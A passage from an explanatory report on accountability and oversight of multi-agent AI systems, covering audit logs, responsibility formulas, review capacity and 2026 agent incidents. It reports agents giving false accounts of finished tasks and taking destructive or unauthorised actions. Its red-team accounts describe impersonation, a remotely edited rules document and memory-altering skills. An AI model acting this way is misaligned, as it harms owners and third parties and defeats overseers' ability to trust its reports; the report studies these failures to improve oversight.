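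Cancellation is harder still when the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three kinds of system: those with a single governing organisation, shared environments where several organisations agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. One organisation can reach every agent itself only in the first kind. If the payment agent belongs to an outside company, the clerk's employer can ask it to stop, but how quickly it stops depends on the contract and that company's software.

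Even a cancellation that works perfectly doesn't undo completed steps. If the payment agent had already sent 12 of the 30 payments, someone would need to find out which ones and try to recover the money.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether a model could work out from a log which agent had caused a failure. They used failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which human annotators had identified the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. The models tested are now well over a year old, and newer ones probably do better. But with accuracy near those levels, a company could use a model's answer as a lead, and an investigator would still have to confirm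 it.

The clerk's request shows why the task is difficult. If the coordinator had passed on the reason for the hold, the matching agent would probably have left the chairs off the list. The payment also wouldn't have happened if the matching agent had obeyed "Hold the chairs". Under the rule about the earliest step, the coordinator is at fault, even though the matching agent ignored an explicit instruction. A different rule could reasonably place the fault with the matching agent.

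Any such method also depends on how complete the log is. Even a correct answer identifies a piece of software, which helps an engineer fix the fault but doesn't establish which person or organization should be held accountable for it.

### Dividing responsibility by formula

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) proposes a way to divide responsibility along a chain of agents. Each handoff has a delegation degree, α, the share of decision authority that passes to the next agent. At 0 the subagent can only recommend an action, and at 1 it acts without review. The framework is mainly designed to lower α as risk rises. For example, a planned medical evaluation treats any α above 0.70 as unsafe for the most severely ill patients.

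In a chain of *k* agents, the accountability weight of agent *j* is the share of authority that reached it, multiplied by the share it kept:

*w*ⱼ = α₁α₂…αⱼ(1 − αⱼ₊₁)

The last agent keeps everything that reaches it, so its weight is α₁α₂…αₖ. With delegation degrees of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are:

| Agent | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.18 |
| Second | 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.36 |
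| Third | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 |
| **Total** | | **0.90** |

The weights here add up to 0.90, although Sun claims they always add up to one. The sum starts with the first agent to receive delegated authority, so it leaves out the 1 − 0.9 = 0.10 kept by whoever started the chain. In the proof, neighbouring terms cancel and leave α₁, where Sun has written 1. Starting the index at zero, with *w*₀ = 1 − α₁, corrects the total.

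This is easy to fix, but the missing share belongs to the originator at the top of the chain, who may be the only person in it. Someone who trusted the claim might scale the three weights up to 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, leaving the originator with no responsibility.

Sun also gives an upper limit for any one agent's weight, 1 − (1 − ᾱ)ᵏ, where ᾱ is the highest degree in the chain. In this example the limit is 0.999 and the largest weight is 0.36, so the limit is correct but almost useless. A planned test on 10,000 random chains would check this limit but not whether the weights add up to one. The first version of the paper reports no experimental results.

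Even with the index corrected, the formula creates an incentive to supervise less, because a company could reduce its recorded share of responsibility by doing so. An originator who keeps 10% of the authority has a weight of 0.10, and one who delegates everything has a weight of zero. If every degree is 1, the last agent carries all the responsibility.

The weights also don't depend on what each agent did. The first agent's weight would still be 0.18 even if it dropped the clerk's instruction and the other two did exactly as it asked. At best, the formula gives a rough idea of where in the chain the decisions were made.

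A deeper objection to dividing responsibility is that several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome. Suppose the head of accounts payable let the agents run without any way to enforce a hold, and an engineer gave the payment agent an unrestricted token. Both decisions allowed the chair payment, and discovering the engineer's mistake doesn't make the department head less responsible. If a formula's weights must add up to one, each new party reduces someone else's share, so a company could dilute responsibility just by adding agents to the chain.

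If the supplier refuses to return the £4,180, the loss is a fixed sum, and the parties may have to agree on how to split it. A formula might help them negotiate, but it can't determine who must explain the payment or fix the system.

The framework from Tomašev and colleagues fits this objection better. An agent that accepts a task is accountable for all of it and can't avoid liability by blaming a subcontractor. If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, A holds B liable for C's failure, and B can make its own claim against C. Each claim may cover the entire loss.

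B checks C's work and sends A a signed report on it. These reports could all be true even if the clerk's instruction was lost. For example, the payment agent could report that it had made 30 payments, and the matching agent could confirm that all 30 matched their orders. A person or program also has to compare the result with what the clerk asked for.

### Who could pay

For long delegation chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points set by contract where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human user for new authority. An agent that accepts liability in effect insures the user against its subagents' failures.

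An agent can't accept liability in any useful sense, because it owns nothing and so can't pay for a refund or an investigation. Its acceptance means something only if a company has agreed in advance to cover the costs. Without such an agreement, contract and liability law determine who is liable.

If the coordinator and all its subagents belong to the clerk's employer, the employer pays for any loss regardless of which agent accepts liability. Recording which team will investigate and which budget will cover the loss can still be useful. If an outside company supplies the payment agent, a firebreak could protect the employer, provided the supplier has enough money or insurance to honour it.

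Tomašev and colleagues suggest several sources of money. An agent's operator could put down a deposit and lose it if the work failed, but the deposit has to be related to the possible harm. In their sample bid, the job costs about $5 and the deposit is 50 cents. A signed spending mandate could cap what an agent can pay out, though it wouldn't limit the damage from a deleted database. They also mention insurance, but an insurer would presumably want to know how often delegation chains fail.

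The other option, stopping to ask, brings back the problem of approval by reflex. The clerk would learn even less from a request to renew authority for 30 payments than a programmer learns from a shell command. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the danger of too many requests and warn against putting people in a chain merely to absorb liability. A useful request would state that the clerk had asked to hold the chairs and that this batch includes them, but software that could make that comparison could also have blocked the payment.

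The model shouldn't choose between accepting liability and stopping, because it would be committing someone else's money. The company can set the rule in advance. For example, the head of accounts payable could accept responsibility for everything the coordinator's subagents do within the clerk's grant, and the policy layer could stop the chain when a task needs more authority or has to go to an outside agent. Each new subagent would have the same owner as the agent that started it, unless another named team had agreed to take it on, so even an agent that ran for four minutes and then disappeared would still have an owner.

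## Reconstructing what an agent did and whose it was

When a payment agent runs for four minutes and then disappears, an investigator has to work from the records it left behind. Most business software keeps records designed for human users.

### What an ordinary log leaves out

Suppose the £4,180 payment for the broken chairs has gone out, and the head of accounts payable wants to know why. The accounting system records only that an account called "finance-agents" scheduled the payment to the chair supplier at 09:04. She needs much more information to explain it.

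| What she needs | In this case | Is it in the accounting log? |
|---|---|---|
| The action | £4,180 to the chair supplier at 09:04 | Yes |
| Its inputs | The invoice, and the summary "Schedule these 30 payments" | Only the supplier and amount |
| The permission in force | What the token allowed at 09:04 | Only which account the token belonged to |
| The rule that allowed it | Pay any invoice on the list, with no check for holds | No |
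| The delegation chain | Clerk, coordinator, matching agent, payment agent | No |
| The owner | The head of accounts payable herself | No |

The same log was adequate when a clerk paid the invoices, because she could usually explain what it left out. When an agent pays them, nobody can fill those gaps from memory. The head of accounts payable can look up the token's current permissions, but an engineer may have changed them since the payment.

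The agent framework probably has a fuller record, because it handles every prompt and tool call. Engineers use these traces to find faults, a practice they call observability. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that observability does not meet an auditor's needs, because the traces often omit approvals, retries and handoffs between agents and are seldom protected against later changes. For example, a transcript on the clerk's laptop is as easy to edit as any other file there.

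### When the evidence can't settle a question

Nian and colleagues want a record to show what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They claim that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". This seems right for explanation and repair, but it is a little too strong for compensation, since a company can repay a supplier without knowing what went wrong.

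The same action can be proper or improper depending on what came before it. In one example, a log shows that an agent read customer records and then sent an email. The log omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the log can't tell whether the email was routine or an attempt to get around the block.

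A compliance check can also have three outcomes instead of two. Under the clerk's rule, she must approve any payment above £5,000, so the builder's invoice for £6,200 needs her approval. If the log records her approval, the payment complied. If it records that nobody asked her, the payment broke the rule. If the log has no field for approvals, the question is undecidable, however many entries the log has. Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they admit isn't a deep result. In practice, it means that a company should write down the rules it may later want to check, then make sure the log has a field for everything those rules mention.

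This works only for rules that software can check, such as "No payment above £5,000 without approval". Software can't check "Pay only for goods that arrived in good condition" unless someone records the condition of the goods.

### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues propose two measures for the delegation chain. For each action *s*, the full chain ρ(*s*) runs from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started it. The recovered chain ρ̂(*s*) is the part an auditor can reconstruct from the log, working back from the action to the first gap. *S* is the set of actions that matter for policy.

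Attribution Completeness (AC) is the share of actions whose whole chain is recoverable:

AC = (number of actions in *S* where ρ̂(*s*) is as long as ρ(*s*)) ÷ (number of actions in *S*)

Attribution Chain Depth (ACD) is the average length of the recovered chains:

ACD = (total length of all the recovered chains) ÷ (number of actions in *S*)

Here is an invented log of five actions from the clerk's payment run:

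| Action | Full chain | Who appears in the log | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | Coordinator, clerk | Both | 2 of 2 |
| Look up the orders | Matching agent, coordinator, clerk | All three | 3 of 3 |
| Pay for the chairs | Payment agent, matching agent, coordinator, clerk | Payment agent | 1 of 4 |
| Pay the builder | Payment agent, matching agent, coordinator, clerk | Payment agent, clerk | 1 of 4 |
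| Email the builder | Payment agent, matching agent, coordinator, clerk | Payment agent, matching agent | 2 of 4 |

Two of the five chains are complete, so AC = 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. The recovered chains add up to 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 9, so ACD = 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8. A perfect log would have an ACD of 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4. An ACD of 1.8 is hard to interpret without that maximum, because it would be nearly perfect for a company whose chains each had only two members.

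The builder's payment counts as 1 even though the clerk's name is in the log, because the two agents between her and the payment are missing. This is strict but reasonable, since her name shows only that she started something, and her £5,000 limit was lost in the steps missing from the log.

AC depends heavily on which actions a company includes. If this log had another 100 order lookups, all with complete chains, AC would rise to 102 ÷ 105, or 0.97, but both payments would still be untraceable. A company would learn more by calculating AC separately for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

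Even a perfect score doesn't establish who owns the agent. The chain ends with the person who made the request, here the clerk, and doesn't include the head of accounts payable, who decided that agents could pay suppliers. An investigator has to find her name elsewhere, such as in a register of agents and owners that keeps old entries and so shows who owned the agent on the day.

### Why the agent's explanation is not a record

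An agent's own account of what it did can be unreliable, as it was after the PocketOS and Replit deletions. Some agents in the *Agents of Chaos* experiments reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished.

An agent's saved notes are no better as evidence. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw and found a skill that instructed the agent to change its long-term memory file. If a malicious skill did this, later sessions would start from altered notes with no sign that they had changed.

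An agent's explanation can still help an investigator decide where to look. If the payment agent reports that the matching agent sent it all 30 invoices, the investigator can check that against the message between them, provided the framework kept it.

### Protecting the record

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of an audit trail from 0 to 3, and each level leaves a weakness.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
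|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries | Someone may still be able to alter the contents of an entry |
| 2 | Hash-chained: each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before | Someone with full control can rewrite the log and recompute the fingerprints |
| 3 | Signed: outsiders can verify entries with a public key | Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false entry |

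How much protection a log needs depends on who might doubt it. A plain database that the agent can't access may be enough for the company's own inquiry. A supplier in a dispute would have good reason to want stronger protection, since the company could have edited the database. Signing the log after an incident doesn't help much, because the signature can't show that nobody changed the entries before it was signed.

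Speed doesn't appear to be an obstacle to keeping such records. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a tool they built that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the request, result and decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and under 24 milliseconds for 99% of calls, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. But Aegis reliably recorded only the immediate agent and session, not the full delegation chain, so it would probably have had the same gaps as the invented log. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't yet fully audited any deployed system.

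There are few good substitutes for lost logs. The same group has tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, so that someone with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which part. With groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text units correctly. In a harder test, with all agent identities removed, agent-level accuracy was only 21–24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The company has to set up the signal in advance, and it survives only in text, so an action such as a bank transfer doesn't carry it.

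### What developers disclose

A company choosing an agent can try to find out beforehand what records and controls it will get. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, is the most systematic attempt to collect this information. They recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used products, using public information available up to 31 December 2025, but didn't test how the products behaved. Seven of the researchers wrote the entries, and at least one other person checked each entry. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct errors, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments.

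| Finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Safety-related entries with no public information | 135 of 240 |
| Products with no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a rate limit | 12 of 30 |
| Products with no documented way to stop the agent, although it runs autonomously | 4 of 30 |
| Products with no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 of 30 |
| Products with detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 of 30 |

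The 240 entries cover eight safety questions for each product. Gaps were most common among agents for business workflows, at 66%, and least common among chat products, at 44%. This is a problem because workflow agents are more likely than chat products to pay suppliers. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight questions.

The researchers wrote "None found" when they found no public documentation of a feature, and "None" only when they confirmed that the feature was absent. A vendor marked "None found" may still provide audit features to customers under contract, and large buyers can ask about them. The index also predates the incidents of 2026, and individual entries may have changed since, because Staufer and colleagues accept corrections through its website.

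Nian and colleagues treat security flaws in open-source code as indirect evidence of poor records, reasoning that a system with unchecked tool inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. Their scan of six well-known agent projects produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. Such findings are a weak measure of record-keeping. When they scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the same tool, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because the tool had flagged deliberate design choices.

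The index has stronger evidence on whether outsiders can identify an agent. Only 7 of the 30 products publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website can check, while 6 are designed to look like an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent is the only product that signs its web requests, which lets a site confirm where they came from. With most of the other products, the owner of a damaged website may be unable to tell whose agent did the damage.

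### How long it took to identify the agents

In three incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents acted on other organisations' systems without permission. Connecting each incident to OpenAI took anywhere from days to months.

| Incident | Started | Affected organisation | Connected to OpenAI | Days from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Disclosed it on 16 July | 20 July, by OpenAI | 9 |
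| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Did not detect it | By 10 September, when OpenAI reported it | At most 84 |
| RubyGems | 11 May (main wave) | Noticed by 12 May | 11 September, by outside researchers | 123 |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed the intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later, according to its technical report on the incident. Each company held only part of the evidence. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had for the first time named the outside service through which its agents reached the internet. Hugging Face had not mentioned the service in its own account. Nian and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how several parties that each hold part of a record can reach one verdict without any of them seeing all of it.

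In Australia, the agent was researching public medical spending when it reached non-public files on a government statistics portal. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that patient records had been accessed, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

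The 84 days therefore combine at least two delays, the time before OpenAI noticed the access and the time before it told anyone, and the published accounts don't separate them. OpenAI needs better monitoring if it found the access on 9 September, but faster disclosure if it found it in June. Only its internal records can show when it found the access.

Even after OpenAI reported the breach, it took 13 days to become public. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives the timeline. OpenAI emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. The agency told the national cyber security centre on 15 September and the responsible minister that week. Albanese's office heard at the weekend, and he announced the breach on 23 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that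 emails and texts show delays in Canberra. A public mailbox was a poor place to send such a message, but the two sides seem to have had no agreed contact for such incidents.

### RubyGems and the missing owner

RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language, was flooded with junk and malicious packages in May. A board member of the organisation behind RubyGems called the incident a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign" from new accounts, Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026) reported at the time. Investigators assumed that people were responsible, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti dietro l'attacco a RubyGems di maggio*.

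The Nightingale Collective, a non-profit research group, connected the packages to OpenAI four months later. Its evidence was circumstantial. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or author field, but anyone could have typed "oai" into a package name, perhaps to blame OpenAI. The code also looked AI-written. OpenAI had already confirmed that the agents in an earlier incident were its own, and the agents in this one had opened 49 of the same files. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) finds the similarity to the earlier incident the most convincing evidence.

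OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks", as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that the company was still investigating on 15 September. There is now little doubt that the agents were OpenAI's, but why they behaved this way has not been fully explained.

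The Nightingale Collective understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them about the attack. Willison sees two possibilities, both bad in his view. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after the later incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems.

Because of the delay, RubyGems could block accounts and suspend registration but couldn't ask the agents' owner to stop them. TecnoAndroid reports that the agents published another 88 packages after registration reopened, and continued until 18 June. RubyGems might have stopped them in May if it had had the owner's name and phone number.

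It is also harder to establish what did not happen. The agents had tried to steal users' access keys. RubyGems found no evidence that they succeeded, but the researchers said they couldn't rule it out, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. A lack of evidence is less reassuring when the logs are less complete. Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs RubyGems, had run into this problem in an unrelated dispute over which people had access to its systems. It paid for a full independent audit, which was inconclusive because key logs no longer existed.

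### The deleted television season

In the RubyGems case, people blamed humans for something agents had done. People can also wrongly blame an agent for what a human did, and a case in Sweden shows how hard it can be to tell from outside which of them was responsible.

The production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge* weeks before its premiere. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and the agent had deleted the season. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. The raw footage survived, but the backup of the edit had failed, so hundreds of people may have to rebuild the edit.

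TV4's explanation changed as the story spread. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the broadcaster first blamed a technical fault and said it knew of no AI involvement. Its programme director then denied that an agent had acted on its own. Later that day, TV4 said its investigation had found that the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, the programme director's remarks did not entirely rule out AI.

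Both accounts could be true. If an employee gave an agent permission to delete files on a production server, "human factor" and "an agent deleted it" would both fairly describe the cause. It may also be that no agent was involved and Aftonbladet's anonymous sources were wrong. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Outsiders therefore can't tell which version is true. A server log might show what happened, but only if the agent had its own account. If it used an editor's login, the log would show the editor deleting the season.

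A company can benefit from blaming either an agent or an employee for a failure. Blaming the agent can make the company's carelessness look like bad luck, while blaming the employee can protect its plans to use more AI. A record that neither the company nor the employee controls would protect the employee as well as the company's customers.

### What fuller records cost

A complete record of the invoice agent's inputs would include suppliers' bank details, every email the agent opened and every instruction the clerk typed. It would be a second copy of the company's sensitive data and a minute-by-minute account of the clerk's work. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that such a record can conflict with the principle in European data protection law that organisations should keep no more personal data than they need.

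They suggest recording selectively, removing sensitive details or storing cryptographic fingerprints in place of documents, but they haven't established which of these would leave enough for an audit. An auditor could use a fingerprint to confirm that a particular PDF was the one the agent read, but couldn't recover the contents from the fingerprint if nobody had kept the PDF.

Storage is easier to manage, but a careless design can waste a lot of it because the prompt grows at each step of the agent loop. Suppose a run has 200 tool calls and each adds 5 kilobytes. Saving the entire prompt every time would take about 100 megabytes, mostly repeated text, while saving only the additions would take 1 megabyte. The smaller log also has to record each time the framework shortened the conversation, or an investigator will think the prompt still contained information that had been removed.

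Deleting old logs saves space and protects privacy, but it can also remove records that are needed later. A developer that kept its agents' logs for only 90 days could not have checked its May records when the Nightingale Collective published its report in September 2026. A company could keep full documents for a few weeks and the basic facts of each action, permission and chain for much longer.

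Finally, someone has to spend time reading the record. Nian and colleagues define Audit Detection Latency as the delay between a violation and the earliest moment when the record is sufficient to reveal it. With a complete, immediate log, that delay is close to zero even if nobody opens the log for 84 days. A company should therefore also measure how long it takes before a person acts.

Software can do much of the reading. A nightly search for payments above £5,000 with no approval on record would have found the builder's £6,200 by the next morning. If the search also flagged hundreds of harmless payments, the head of accounts payable would soon stop checking its results carefully, as programmers do with permission prompts. The search would also have missed the payment for the chairs, because the clerk had put it on hold only in a message.

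## Why faster and more useful agents can be harder to govern

An agent that clears a month's invoices overnight is worth more to a company than one that drafts replies, but it also leaves far more for someone to check. The claim that agents get harder to govern as they improve rests on four arguments, each of which needs different evidence: features combine to create risks that none of them has alone, agents act faster than people can review, people check less as their trust grows, and the company that benefits from the speed doesn't bear all the harm.

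### Six agents and twenty researchers

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents running on OpenClaw (Shapira, Wendler et al., *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Each agent had an email account, long-term memory, access to the chat service Discord and a shell on its own isolated virtual machine, and could rewrite its own instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent's owner had set it up and controlled its machine. Everyone else could talk to the agent but had no authority over it.

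In one failure, a researcher sent another person's agent, Ash, a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but she kept pressing, and it proposed resetting its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, then approved again when Ash checked with her. Ash wiped the mail client from its machine and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner, whom nobody had asked, had to reinstall the client by hand. He could still see the email on the provider's website.

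Ash asked for confirmation before doing something drastic, as a permission prompt is meant to do, but the person it asked had no right to give permission.

Other agents obeyed strangers just as readily. Doug and Mira ran shell commands and moved files for a researcher who didn't own them, and generally refused only requests that looked openly suspicious. When a researcher claimed to be short of time, Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another email contained an invented person's Social Security number, bank account and medical details. Jarvis refused a researcher's direct request for the Social Security number, but when the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis handed it over with all of these details visible.

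Ash made other false reports besides the one that the secret was gone. After a researcher complained that Ash had named him in a public post, Ash removed the names from its memory files and claimed that the record was gone, although the names were still in the conversation it was working from. More than a dozen times, it announced that it had finished responding and then responded again. Shapira and colleagues consider such reports a particular danger of agents, because people and other software may base their next decision on them.

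### How the features combined

Two of the failures show the effect of combined features especially clearly. In the first, a researcher changed his Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the impersonation because the account's ID hadn't changed. The researcher then tried again in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the first attempt, and succeeded. Ash deleted its memory and configuration files and accepted new instructions about who its administrator was.

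In the other, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to it in memory, but the document was on GitHub, where the researcher could still edit it. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and it sent the link to another agent without being asked.

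| Failure | What combined | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Wiped mail client | Messages from strangers, and a shell | Accepting shell requests only from the owner |
| False owner | Private channels, memory that didn't carry over, and control by chat | Checking the account ID in every channel |
| Altered constitution | Long-term memory, an outside document, and the right to remove members | Saving a fixed copy of the document |

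The researchers didn't remove features one at a time, so they couldn't measure how much each combination added to the risk. The mechanism is still fairly clear. A stranger needs some channel to the agent to reach a shell, and needs more than that channel to wipe a mail client. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that a weakness in one agent can spread to other agents and services, and argues for protecting the model, memory, skills and tools together.

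But the last column of the table suggests that a company doesn't always need a complicated defence, since removing one part of a dangerous combination may be enough. Shapira and colleagues propose checking the account ID, but caution that an agent working across several services may not have one stable ID to check.

Autonomy played a small part in most of these failures. OpenClaw prompted each agent every half hour to look for work, and agents could also schedule their own jobs, but they rarely did so unless a person told them to. Before an update on 10 February, scheduled jobs often failed to run. Most of the failures followed a message from a person, so keeping runs short would not have prevented them.

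### What the agents resisted, and what the study can show

The agents also withstood several attacks. One researcher hid malicious instructions in encoded text, an image and fake system commands, trying to make an agent spread them to other agents. The agent identified the instructions and refused to spread them, including in more than 14 variations of one approach. An agent refused to forge the sender of an email, however harmless the researcher made it sound. An agent named Jarvis wouldn't edit stored emails directly, even though it shared storage with the mail server.

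Two agents, Doug and Mira, rejected an email that claimed an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Their check was weaker than it looked, because they asked for confirmation from the Discord account that the email said was stolen. In another case, combining features made the agents safer. Doug told Mira in a shared channel that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to both of them, and they agreed to be more cautious.

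On the project's website, Shapira counts ten vulnerabilities and six safety behaviours. The study shows that such failures can happen, but these counts don't show how often they would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for failures and didn't document every unsuccessful attempt. Several of them had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

The setup also made failures more likely. In the web edition, Shapira and colleagues say they lifted OpenClaw's default restrictions on shell and tool use and didn't follow its security advice that agents aren't meant for several users and that untrusted people shouldn't be able to message them directly. The results are therefore a poor guide to how a carefully configured agent behaves, but a better one to what might happen if a busy team gave an assistant every permission and added it to a shared channel.

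### Three hundred actions and one reviewer

Suppose a company runs ten agents, and each takes 30 consequential actions an hour, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers. Together they take 300. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each action can check 30 an hour, or 10%. More generally, if *n* agents each take *a* actions an hour and a check takes *t* minutes, one reviewer can cover:

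share reviewed = 60 ÷ (*n* × *a* × *t*)

Doubling either the number of agents or their speed halves the share of their work that one reviewer can check. Checking everything ten agents do would take ten reviewers, which would remove much of the reason for using agents.

Software could instead flag the riskiest 5% for review. That is 15 actions an hour, which takes the reviewer 30 minutes. The workload is now manageable, but the risk has moved to the 285 actions that nobody looks at. Suppose 3 of the 300 actions are harmful and the software flags 2 of them:

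| Method | Harmful actions stopped per hour, on average |
|---|---|
| A careful reviewer checks a random 10% | 0.3 |
| A careful reviewer checks the flagged 5% | 2 |
| A reviewer checks the flagged 5% but spots only 13.6% of the harmful ones, like Anthropic's testers | 0.27 |

Flagging is much better than random checks if the reviewer reads carefully, but most of the advantage disappears if the reviewer approves out of habit. The last row may be too pessimistic, since people might pay more attention when 2 in every 15 requests are bad.

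The company may also never find out about the harmful actions its software fails to flag, which in this example is one an hour. The reviewer could use the spare 30 minutes each hour to check 15 of the 285 unflagged actions at random. Over a 40-hour week, that would uncover about two of the 40 misses. This would prevent little harm, but the company could use the results to estimate how many harmful actions its software misses.

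### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He, Agarwal and colleagues, examines what happened when output outran review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged each month by using AI. The study's data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

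Output per active developer roughly doubled after ten months. By then, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's own labels. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
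| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

If the shares and the growth in volume cover the same months, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.7), even though their share fell. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11 ≈ 9).

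Individual reviewers seem to have had little attention to spare. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Among pull requests that a person commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours to complete before the increase, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass human review rather than by reviewing faster.

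The coarse measures of quality barely changed, giving little sign that more bad code got through. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. After the researchers accounted for how busy developers were, they also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature.

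He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. This may be because automated review caught what people used to catch, because human review never caught much, or because the harm is slow to appear. The merge rate is weak evidence because the company had changed who decides what gets merged, and reversals miss faults that nobody notices. They acknowledge that their measures can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

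These results also come from only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, and its developers chose when to start using AI. A company that reviewed supplier payments the same way might get less steady results, because payments are harder to undo.

Flat quality doesn't settle the accountability question either. Late in the study, the company began letting software approve some pull requests automatically. If one of these causes an outage a year later, the company may struggle to find anyone who has read the code. He and his colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review and tracking code that people no longer read.

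### What experienced users do differently

People may also review less because they trust the agent more, even if they have time to check. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of practitioners admitted becoming less careful over time. Anthropic's February 2026 usage study recorded what people did, and its results are mixed.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. But Anthropic found that more experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. It interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and intervening when necessary.

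Journalists drew different conclusions from the same study. The Decoder wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often, while Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* emphasised that they interrupt more. Both are defensible because the interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but rises by only four percentage points.

Experienced users' higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean that they supervise more closely. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may simply replace refusals. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, with more actions per turn. Suppose a new user interrupts 5% of turns, each containing 10 actions, and an experienced user interrupts 9% of turns, each containing 30. The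 experienced user then interrupts a larger share of turns but only 3 times per 1,000 actions, compared with 5 for the new user.

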